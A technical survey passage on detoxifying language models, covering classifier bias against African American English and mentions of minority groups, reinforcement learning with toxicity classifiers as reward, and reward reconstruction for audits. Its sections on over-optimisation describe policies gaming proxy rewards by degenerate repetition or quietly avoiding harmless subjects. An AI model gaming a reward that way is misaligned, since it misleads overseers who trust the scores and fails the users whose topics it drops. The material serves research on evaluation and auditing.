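−ln(ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99% of sentences about actresses and accepted everything else would raise the loss on a 50-token sentence by at most 0.09. Welbl and colleagues measured increases of 0.09 to 0.13 across all groups for a filter of this type. They warn that such small gaps don't rule out serious bias. To detect such bias, a developer would have to count how often the model still writes about actresses.

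### Human ratings against automatic scores

The team also had people rate 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters for each text. The ratings showed that the methods reduced toxicity, and models with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. But the scores and ratings did not always match for individual texts. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones after detoxification than before, and after the strongest methods most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms. Of the continuations by the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

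As detoxification removes toxic text, a larger share of the classifier's flags are wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 80 of them and 18 harmless ones, so 82% of its flags are right. If detoxification leaves only five toxic continuations in 1,000, it flags four of them and 20 harmless ones, so 17% of its flags are right. A developer therefore learns less from the remaining high scores as detoxification improves, and lowering those scores further may mostly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

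The raters also disagreed with Perspective about AAE. The team used tweets in both dialects as prompts and compared the continuations:

| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, standard model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, standard model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The Perspective rows give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5, while the human rows give the average rating of single continuations, so figures can be compared only within a row. By Perspective's scores, both models wrote more toxic text after AAE prompts, but the raters saw no clear difference. With 100 texts for each figure, the standard errors run from 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest real difference could have gone undetected. The raters also had no instructions about dialect. In Sap and colleagues'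 experiment, workers without such instructions were more likely to call AAE offensive, so the near-equal ratings are harder to dismiss as excessive leniency towards AAE.

### One classifier as guide and grader

Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with Perspective because it was closest to the measure they would use for evaluation. The automatic result is therefore partly circular, since they removed text that Perspective scored as toxic and then used Perspective's scores to show that the model writes less of it.

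Suppose 100 continuations include ten that are abusive and ten that are harmless but mention gay people. The classifier flags six of the abusive ones and all ten harmless mentions. Steering replaces every flagged text with a harmless one that the classifier accepts. Toxicity as measured by the classifier falls from 16% to zero, but actual toxicity falls only from 10% to 4%, and every mention of gay people is gone. The evaluation counts the removal of those ten mentions as success and misses the four abusive texts that remain.

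Using separate classifiers to filter and grade text helps only if they make different mistakes. Welbl and colleagues filtered finished text with a BERT classifier so that they could keep Perspective for grading. But the BERT classifier was trained on Civil Comments, and Jigsaw produced both that dataset's labels and Perspective. Because their labels are so similar, the two classifiers are likely to share false positives on text that mentions social groups.

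Later work often has the same design. Ko and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal vectors of Llama models, using Jigsaw's competition data, and used it to steer each model. For Llama 3.1, the share of abuse-provoking prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 89% to 17%. Troshin and colleagues also trained on Jigsaw's data and graded with Perspective. They repeated the evaluation with an openly available classifier, and the methods ranked in the same order. The second classifier protects their comparison against changes in Perspective over time, but both classifiers could still reward the same unnecessary avoidance of group names.

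Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, steer a language model by changing the vectors of the prompt. Their program makes small random changes, scores the resulting texts, moves the prompt in the direction that lowers toxicity, and stops once the score is below 0.5. It works with any scorer, even one whose inner workings are hidden. They tested it on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 and graded the results with Perspective, also at a threshold of 0.5. If a developer used Perspective for both steering and grading, the program would stop only once the text was below the grading threshold, which would almost guarantee a good result.

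Human ratings break the circle, provided that the raters don't share the classifier's errors. For AAE, this means including people who speak it.

### Toxicity filters in 2025 and 2026

Xu's and Welbl's teams tested models that are small and old by current standards and had not been further trained to follow instructions. Developers still commonly filter harmful text from training data, but they disclose little about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports. The reports for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning describe toxicity classifiers, while those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mention no method for removing harmful text.

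They also ran several filters on web pages and counted how many sentences naming known people each one removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Simple classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

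"Post-colonial" refers to people from formerly colonised countries and to certain minorities in Western ones. The Jigsaw classifier removed sentences about women two to three times as often as sentences about men, but it removed less than 1% of the sentences about any group. Perspective removed almost nothing. The Wikipedia filter, which is meant to select high-quality text, removed far more, and it removed sentences about men more often than sentences about women. Since Welbl's strictest filter discarded 78% of all documents, its effects may be a poor guide to those of the lighter filters in this comparison.

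*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 collections of training text and found AAE in as few as 0.007% of documents. Filtering C4 with a list of banned words removed about 37% of the documents identified as AAE but only 8% of all documents. The study also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English.

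This last result depends on Blodgett and colleagues' dialect detector, which works badly on web pages. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in 45% of documents with an AAE probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used documents from another collection with an AAE probability of at least 0.8. If the detector did no better there, most of the "AAE" documents weren't in AAE, and a quality filter may have been right to reject them.

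Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four training-data filters with three guard models. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guard models showed a similar gap. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 38% and 22%. The paper doesn't report such a gap for the two toxicity classifiers among the filters, so its clearest evidence concerns word lists and guard models. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. But the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so that share is probably too high for flagged text in general.

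These three studies examine data and filters, but none trains a language model on the filtered text and measures what the model has lost. Recent work on detoxification does change models, but usually checks other outcomes. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which finds harmful tokens in the training data and suppresses their influence, reports toxicity up to ten times lower than in uncensored models. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which works on the training data itself, uses one benchmark for toxicity and another for general knowledge. Ko's team compared sentences about actresses and actors, but measured how toxic the continuations were, not whether the model could still write about both. None of these studies repeats the 2021 tests on a current model, though another study may have, so they don't show whether the loss on AAE persists.

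### Whether lost coverage is an acceptable price

A developer could accept all of this and still choose to detoxify. The methods reduce abuse according to both human and automatic ratings, and the people who benefit include members of the groups that abusive text attacks. Predicting AAE tweets somewhat less well may seem a small drawback, particularly if the model rarely needs to write in AAE. Deas and colleagues report that Finch and colleagues found in 2025 that African American users preferred chatbots that answer in white-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues add that a language model has no identity of its own, so they don't consider it safe for one to use reclaimed slurs, though they allow for exceptions.

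This reply is convincing about what a model writes, but much less so about what it understands. A chatbot still needs to understand questions written in AAE, and Xu and colleagues argue that a model which fails at this forces people to switch dialects to get good service. Perplexity can't show whether a model understands a question, because the model may assign the question low probability and still answer it correctly. A direct test would put the same medical or legal questions to a model in both dialects, before and after detoxification, and compare the share of correct answers. For group mentions, an equivalent test would request harmless text about different groups and count how often the model refuses, changes the subject or leaves the group out.

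The benefit of detoxification also needs to be measured by group. If AAE speakers judged that it had spared them little abuse, they would be bearing its harms for other people's protection. Filtering can also make a model less useful for moderation. In Welbl's experiment, a toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's vectors had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the standard model.

Finally, the side effects of filtering are easier to justify if no less harmful method reduces abuse as much. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether developers should filter at all. They trained models with a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The added posts made the models more toxic before any detoxification. But up to a point they also made toxicity easier to remove afterwards by shifting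 the models' internal vectors, apparently because the models had learned to represent toxicity more separately from other concepts. This separation could help detoxification spare harmless mentions of minority groups. But abusive posts often name the groups they attack, so training on them might instead tie those names more closely to toxicity. To find out, a developer would have to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data at the same level of toxicity, as judged by people, and measure how well each still handles AAE and harmless text about minority groups.

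## A toxicity classifier as the reward in reinforcement learning

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train a classifier's judgements into a language model's weights. The classifier serves as the reward model, and the language model being trained is called the policy. After training, the policy generates text without the classifier, but anything it learned from the classifier's errors remains in its weights.

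### The training loop and its optimum

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The policy writes a continuation for every prompt in a batch.
2. The classifier scores each continuation, and the training program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model.
3. The program adjusts the policy's weights to make continuations with good results more likely and those with poor results less likely.

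Most projects use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the third step, which limits how far a single update can move the policy.

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of writing the text y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. The program tries to maximise

average of [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))], over texts the policy writes

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy drifts. β sets the penalty for drifting, so a larger β weakens the classifier's effect, the opposite of its role in the previous section's steering formula.

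The best possible policy multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the quantity to maximise leaves

β ln Z − β × average of ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

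### How a small bias grows

Suppose everything the original model writes for some prompt is harmless, 10% of it names a certain group, and the classifier gives those texts a reward 0.2 lower than the rest. The optimum multiplies the odds of naming the group by e^(−0.2/β):

| | Odds multiplied by | Share of texts naming the group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 10% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.37 | 3.9% |
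| β = 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but in practice it may stop well before that. It also assumes that every text naming the group loses exactly 0.2. If half of them lost 0.4 and the other half nothing, the average loss would be the same, but at β = 0.05 the share would fall only to 5.3%. Nearly all the remaining texts that name the group would be ones that lose nothing. Finally, the calculation assumes that the prompt leaves open whom to mention. If the prompt already names the group and every continuation loses the same 0.2, the loss cancels out in Z and has no effect.

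The drift penalty offers little protection against this kind of loss. A policy that never mentioned the group but otherwise kept the original proportions would have a KL divergence of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, from the original model. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.005, while avoiding the group raises the average reward by 0.02. The penalty is large when the policy writes texts the original model would hardly ever write, but small when it stops writing some of the texts the original model did write.

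All of this follows from the formula, but none of the reinforcement learning experiments described below measures how often a policy mentions a group before and after training. The closest measurements are of other methods, which made language models worse at predicting AAE and harmless mentions of minority groups. Xu and colleagues attribute that damage to biased labelled data rather than to any particular technique. If they are right, reinforcement learning with the same data should cause similar damage, but they didn't test this.

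### Scores below a moderation threshold

A site with a threshold of 0.7 treats comments with toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.10 in the same way, because it flags neither. In reinforcement learning, the difference counts. How much it counts depends on whether the reward is the probability that a text is harmless or the log-odds of that probability:

| Reward | Text scoring 0.02 | Text scoring 0.10 | Gap | Relative odds multiplied by, at β = 0.2 |
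|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being harmless | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Log-odds of being harmless | 3.89 | 2.20 | 1.69 | 0.0002 |

A developer who used log-odds would probably choose a larger β, since the rewards cover a wider range. The larger β would reduce the problem but not remove it, because small differences between harmless texts would still matter more relative to the difference between harmless and toxic ones. The gap between these two texts is 8% of the gap between texts scoring 0.02 and 0.98 on the probability scale, but 22% on the log-odds scale.

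Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a public example for the company's reinforcement learning library, uses a reward on a scale close to log-odds. Its classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for "neutral" and another for "toxic", and the reward is the "neutral" logit. The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so when one is roughly the negative of the other, the "neutral" logit is about half the log-odds. The gap in the table then becomes about 0.85, still ten times the gap in probability. The developers also tried the probability of "neutral" and the logarithm of the toxicity score, but training went more smoothly with the logit.

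### The Hugging Face example

The example trains three models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They continue prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, each cut to 10 to 15 tokens. The developers kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, because the policy learns more from toxic continuations. On a more general selection of prompts, the classifier gave GPT-2's continuations an average toxicity of 0.016. With such prompts, much of the training signal could come from differences between texts that the classifier scores as harmless.

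To test the results, the developers gave each model 400 toxic comments from another dataset and scored the next 30 tokens it wrote:

| Model | Average toxicity before | Average toxicity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.170 | 0.151 |

The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.32. If the samples before and after training were independent, the difference for GPT-J would have a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the improvement. The gain for the middle model is much too large to be due to chance. However, Hugging Face doesn't name the classifier that produced these final scores. If it also supplied the reward, the test would miss any toxicity it can't detect.

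The reward classifier is a RoBERTa model from *Learning from the Worst*, according to its model card, *LFTW R4 Target*. Vidgen and colleagues trained it partly on edited texts. Sen and colleagues found that training a BERT model on this kind of text made it flag more harmless mentions of groups in real tweets. The reward classifier is a different model, but this result gives a developer good reason to test it on harmless mentions of groups before using it as a reward.

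Hugging Face warns about bias in toxicity classifiers and recommends comparing the fairness and diversity of a model's output before using the model. In its own example, it reports only toxicity.

### Toxicity the classifier does not recognise

A policy has no reason to give up abuse that the classifier accepts. *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's course forum, shows the output of what appears to be the same RoBERTa classifier:

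| Sentence | Reward ("neutral" logit) | Probability of "not hate" |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not hate you" | 4.62 | 99.985% |
| "I hate you" | 4.71 | 99.986% |
| "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta." | 4.31 | 99.965% |

At β = 0.2, the optimum would multiply the probability of "I hate you" relative to "I do not hate you" by 1.6 and divide that of the threat by about five. This is a small reduction for a death threat, given that the formula can almost eliminate harmless texts when the reward gap is 1.69.

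These three sentences come from one user, so they are weak evidence about the classifier's general accuracy. The classifier's outputs may even be correct for hate speech, since the dataset records which group each hateful text attacks and "I hate you" attacks no group. If so, the mistake was using a hate speech classifier as a reward for avoiding toxicity in general.

Abuse that the classifier misses can become more common during training. Suppose 6% of a model's texts contain abuse that the classifier recognises and 4% contain abuse that it scores like harmless text. If training eliminates the first kind, the second makes up 4/94 of the remaining texts, or 4.3%. Studies have repeatedly shown that classifiers detect some kinds of abuse poorly, such as implicit hate, but the increase under reinforcement learning is a prediction from the formula.

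### A reward model trained on six tasks

A developer who wants to protect mentions of minority groups could start with a fairer classifier. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, attempted this with a method they call Reinforce-Detoxify. Their reward model is a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments to do six tasks. The first is to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, the second is to identify types of toxicity such as threats and insults, and the other four are to identify mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. The tasks share BERT's layers, but each has its own output layer. The researchers trained the model for two passes on tasks two to six, which they considered harder, and then for three passes on all six. Only the first task's output supplies the reward.

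Learning to recognise group names as a separate task might help BERT distinguish them from toxicity. But the toxicity task still uses ordinary cross-entropy, so BERT can still lower its loss by treating a group's name as a sign of toxicity. The shared vectors could even make the name easier to use in this way.

The six-task classifier was clearly better than one trained only on toxicity, raising precision from 0.83 to 0.89 and recall from 0.71 to 0.90. For every 100 toxic comments, these figures imply about 11 false alarms instead of 14 and 10 missed comments instead of 29, so most of the improvement is in catching toxicity. Faal and colleagues don't report false alarms by group, so they don't show that the extra tasks reduced identity bias. They also left out the 22% of comments with toxicity labels above 0 but below 0.5, where annotators disagreed and mistakes are probably more common.

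The policy was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and it generated up to 20 tokens per prompt. The training program made a continuation less likely if its reward was lower than that of the policy's most likely continuation. A harmless continuation could therefore become less likely just because another harmless one scored slightly higher.

β started at 0.1, and the program adjusted it to keep the KL divergence near a target of 18:

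e = KL / 18 − 1, limited to the range from −0.1 to 0.1

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the divergence is 20% above the target, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. A target of 18 allows a lot of drift, about 0.9 per token over 20 tokens. In the earlier example, a policy could stop mentioning a group altogether at a divergence of only 0.105.

Faal and colleagues compared their policy with ordinary GPT-2, the DAPT and PPLM methods from the previous section, and DExperts. DExperts steers GPT-2 towards words favoured by a model trained on harmless text and away from words favoured by a model trained on toxic text. The table shows how often at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. The first two rows use *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the others use BOLD, a set of harmless prompts about people and beliefs.

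| Prompts | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | DExperts | Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70.0% | 45.4% | 65.7% | 66.8% | 4.0% |
| Harmless | 23.4% | 13.9% | 33.7% | 21.6% | 0.5% |
| Women | 52.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| Men | 43.4% | 24.4% | 31.4% | 37.2% | 2.0% |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 20.8% | 30.9% | 32.6% | 1.8% |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 24.8% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 1.8% |
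| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 20.9% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 3.4% |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| Religions | 45.3% | 30.4% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 2.0% |

Reinforcement learning lowered the scores far more than any other method for every group. The gap between African and European Americans disappeared. Asian Americans went from one of the lowest rates to the highest, though that rate was still low at 3.4%. The other methods may have been poorly tuned, since PPLM made GPT-2 more toxic after harmless prompts. Perspective and the reward model both rely on Jigsaw's labels, so shared errors could explain some of the drop.

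The BOLD results measure how toxic the rest of a sentence is after the prompt has introduced a person or belief, so they can't show whether the policy avoids mentioning minority groups. To measure avoidance, a researcher would use prompts that don't specify a group, such as "My neighbour is", and count how often each group appears.

Faal and colleagues also report perplexity, which they appear to have calculated on the models' own continuations, whereas Xu and colleagues used text written by people. For six of the seven categories, it stayed within about 9% of GPT-2's. A lower value, such as the fall from 81 to 74 for Latino Americans, may just mean that the policy wrote more predictable sentences. For religion, perplexity rose from 71 to 95, and Faal and colleagues conclude that this text no longer resembled existing writing. The policy may have been avoiding ordinary words about religion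 because the classifier rated them as more toxic. But the paper combines seven religious categories, including atheism, so we can't tell whether prompts about Muslims fared worse than prompts about Christians.

The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a second policy trained the same way but with the single-task classifier as its reward. Without it, the low scores show that reinforcement learning is effective at lowering a toxicity classifier's scores, but not that the five extra tasks changed how the policy treats groups.

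### Over-optimisation

A classifier's score is a proxy for what people would call toxic. If training optimises the score too far, the score can keep improving while the text gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 by training policies on one reward model and judging the results with a second, "gold" model that stood in for people. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

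*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up with reward models trained on human preferences. PPO on the proxy reached a proxy score of 5.38 and a gold score of 3.52. Adding a KL penalty at β = 0.02 lowered the proxy score to 5.20 but raised the gold score to 3.78, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.86 to 1.42.

For toxicity, the most direct evidence comes from Faal and colleagues, whose policy produced repetitive continuations when they removed the penalty. After "I see a Black woman with", it repeated "the relationship with" until it reached the length limit. With the penalty, it wrote about a large family. The paper shows only five prompts for each version, but the failure is obvious in most of them. A classifier trained on real comments is unlikely to rate such repetition as toxic.

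Over-optimisation could also be less obvious, with the policy writing fluently but avoiding more and more harmless subjects. The remaining high scores in Welbl and colleagues' experiment suggest how. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the standard model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. With strict filtering, its share of these high-scoring continuations rose to 30.2%. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and 34% unclear. Training a policy to lower the remaining scores would strongly reward it for not mentioning these groups. This is again a prediction, because Welbl's team filtered data and did not use reinforcement learning.

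A drift penalty works well against repetitive text, because the original model would almost never write such text. The penalty does much less to stop the policy from avoiding certain subjects, as the earlier calculation shows. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that the policy still covers the same subjects as the original model.

### Reconstructing the reward from the policy

Someone who receives a detoxified model often can't inspect the classifier that shaped it. In principle, the model and its original version together reveal the reward. For two texts y and y′ that answer the same prompt, the formula for the optimum gives

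r(y) − r(y′) = β × [ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) − ln(π*(y′) / π₀(y′))]

Z cancels out. In the worked example with β = 0.2, the odds of naming the group fell to 0.37 times their original value, and 0.2 × ln 0.37 is about −0.2, the classifier's bias. An auditor who doesn't know β can still recover the relative sizes of reward differences. But the calculation needs probabilities from the models before and after training, and it works only if training came close to the optimum.

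Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from the behaviour it produced. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, a study they have since revised, tried this on two small Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They detoxified the models by PPO with a known toxicity classifier, whose rewards in their examples run from −3.84 to 5.31 and so can't be probabilities. Then they trained a new linear layer on a language model's internal vectors to give harmless text a higher reward than toxic text. If x is the harmless text's reward minus the toxic text's reward, the basic loss is

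−x if x is positive, and −2x if x is negative

so putting a pair in the wrong order costs twice as much as an equally large correct gap gains. The experiments used heavier penalties, of 5 and 10.

The reconstructed rewards recognised toxicity fairly well. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the harmless sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones. The larger model's reward identified 95.2% of the toxic sentences but misclassified 26% of the harmless ones as toxic. These rates imply accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6%, lower than the 84.2% and 88.5% that the paper gives elsewhere.

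An auditor, however, needs to recover the original classifier's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. The larger model's reconstruction agreed with the original classifier on 72.0% of the sentences and was right where the original was wrong on 14.6%. Together with the reconstruction's accuracy, these figures imply that the original misjudged about 17% of the sentences and that the reconstruction repeated only about one in eight of those mistakes. An audit based on the reconstruction would therefore miss most of the original's errors.

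The training data may explain this. Joselowitz and colleagues describe their aim as learning from perfect demonstrations, and they seem to have used sentences that people had labelled toxic or harmless rather than text from before and after detoxification. If so, the reconstruction could have learned to recognise toxicity from the human labels. When they used a policy that training had barely changed, the smaller model's reconstruction classified every test sentence as harmless, and the larger model's detected only 18.4% of the toxic ones.

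Several different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Over 60 rounds of training, Joselowitz and colleagues found eight versions for the smaller model that classified toxicity about equally well but gave rewards of very different sizes. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a weakness in an audit, however, because the effect of a bias depends on the size of the gap between rewards. For example, the original classifier gave a harmless notice about deleting a Wikipedia page a reward of 5.21 and a paraphrase of it 5.28, while the smaller model's reconstruction gave them 14.29 and 6.62. Both classify the two texts as harmless, but using the reconstruction as a reward would strongly favour the notice's original wording.

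New policies trained with the reconstructed rewards were about as toxic as those trained with the original classifier. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the reconstructed reward and to 6.7% with the original. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the reconstructed reward and to 22.2% with the original, so there was little detoxification to reproduce.

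Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on pairs that the reconstruction gets wrong or leaves ambiguous, using 20,000 samples chosen for detoxification. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards and flags where the estimate is unreliable. Beigi and colleagues have their reconstruction pick out one response by the trained model from several by the original model. For five known preference-trained rewards, its ranking of responses correlated at 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ranking.

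A high overall correlation could still hide a bias that affects a few sentences about one group. Joselowitz and colleagues didn't test their reconstructions by group. Because they had the original classifier, they could have swapped the group named in harmless sentences and compared how much each swap changed the original and reconstructed rewards.

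## Reward models trained on human preferences

People want a chatbot to be helpful and accurate as well as non-toxic, so developers often train a reward model on people's choices between responses. They build it much like a toxicity classifier, by adding a scoring layer to a pretrained language model and fine-tuning it on human judgements. But for a reward model, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and weigh safety against other qualities when they choose.

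Some reward models fall between the two types. *BiasGRPO* (2026) fine-tunes RoBERTa to score sentences for social bias and uses the scores as a reward. The paper checks the model against Perspective API's identity attack scores and acknowledges a risk of circularity and inherited bias.

### Learning from comparisons

For a prompt x, let r(x, y) be the score of response y. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the usual loss for one comparison:

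loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that people prefer the chosen response. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, so a score means little by itself and has no natural threshold like the 0.5 or 0.7 of a toxicity classifier.

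A shortcut can still develop. Suppose that in 100 comparisons only one of the two responses names a certain group, and annotators prefer that response 40 times. If this feature were the reward model's only input, its best weight would be ln(40/60), or −0.41. Comparisons in which both responses name the group, or neither does, don't affect the weight. The annotators may have had good reasons for all 100 choices, such as factual errors in the rejected responses. But as Hahm and colleagues point out, a comparison records which response is better but not why. With this weight and β = 0.2, the optimum in the previous section would cut the odds of naming the group to 0.13 times their original value.

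### African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on AAE and on what they call White Mainstream English (WME). They started with RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. After removing programming questions, they had 1,843 prompts, almost all in WME. They translated the prompts and both responses into AAE with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. In earlier work, AAE speakers had checked the rules. They rated translations made with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

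The team also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Most of the AAE texts were tweets, so these pairs had no prompts and no better or worse response. The table gives Cohen's d, the difference between average scores divided by a measure of how much scores vary.

| Test | Result for the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better response | Less accurate in AAE for all 17, by 4 percentage points on average |
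| Scores for translated texts | Higher for WME in all 17 (d from 0.44 to 1.03) |
| Scores for texts written by people | Higher for WME in 6, higher for AAE in 9, no significant difference in 2 |
| Responses to a prompt in AAE | Higher for WME responses in all 17 (d from 0.34 to 0.85) |
| Responses to a prompt in WME | Higher for WME responses in all 17 (d from 0.39 to 0.96) |

The loss of accuracy was statistically significant for 12 models and reached 7 points for two of them. Some individual errors were serious. One model preferred a refusal when a user asked in WME for their partner's iPhone PIN, but it preferred a response that gave a PIN when the translation dropped the word "is" from the question.

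The last two rows concern the effect on conversation. Training a model on these rewards would push it toward answering in WME even when the user writes in AAE. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want, and the African American users in Finch and colleagues' study preferred answers in WME. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because a reward model that ranks answers wrongly doesn't help AAE speakers, whichever dialect the answers are in.

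The evidence that reward models penalise AAE itself is mixed. They gave lower scores to rule-based translations into AAE, which can read oddly, but did not consistently do so for AAE written by people. Mire and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because the human-written texts were tweets without prompts, unlike the data reward models are trained on. Rewriting the benchmark with equally unusual spellings that belong to no dialect would show how much of the drop in scores comes from odd text in general. An even better test would have AAE speakers write the prompts and responses and choose between the responses, because the present test assumes that people would prefer the same responses after translation.

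Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the data used to train reward models, which could partly explain the errors. When the comparisons include few examples of a dialect, a reward model relies more on what its base model learned.

### Values from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining influences reward models. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as a possible answer. Some of the models were built from Meta's Llama and the others from Google's Gemma. In earlier work, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variations of "Love", although the same developer trained both on the same preference comparisons.

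The team measured such differences with lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). On 27 positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

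The team then compared the language models themselves and found that the probabilities Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to the words differed in the same way, in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions. The difference therefore arose before any training on comparisons for a reward model.

They also compared the two families by the formula that recovers a reward from a model before and after reinforcement learning. It can be applied to any two models by asking which reward would turn one into the other. Very rare tokens would dominate the result, so the team weighted each token by its average probability:

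score = ½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 scores 0.48. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in 100,000 has a far larger ratio but scores only 0.00005. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

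These comparisons can't show how much the base model matters once a developer has plenty of preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings. They trained on either about 77,000 preference comparisons from one dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. With the first dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

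The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. It took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. That was not enough in a further test with a third family, Qwen. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though that team's method was designed to preserve more of the base model's abilities.

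This experiment gives stronger evidence of an influence from pretraining than the toxicity experiments do, because the team changed the base model while keeping the comparisons and settings the same. It may overstate the influence under other training methods. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Updating all the weights might erase more of the base model's preferences. The experiment also covers one-word answers and general values, such as a preference for "freedom" over "love", which is harmless in itself. It does not test toxicity or attitudes to particular groups.

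### Stereotypes that cancel in the average

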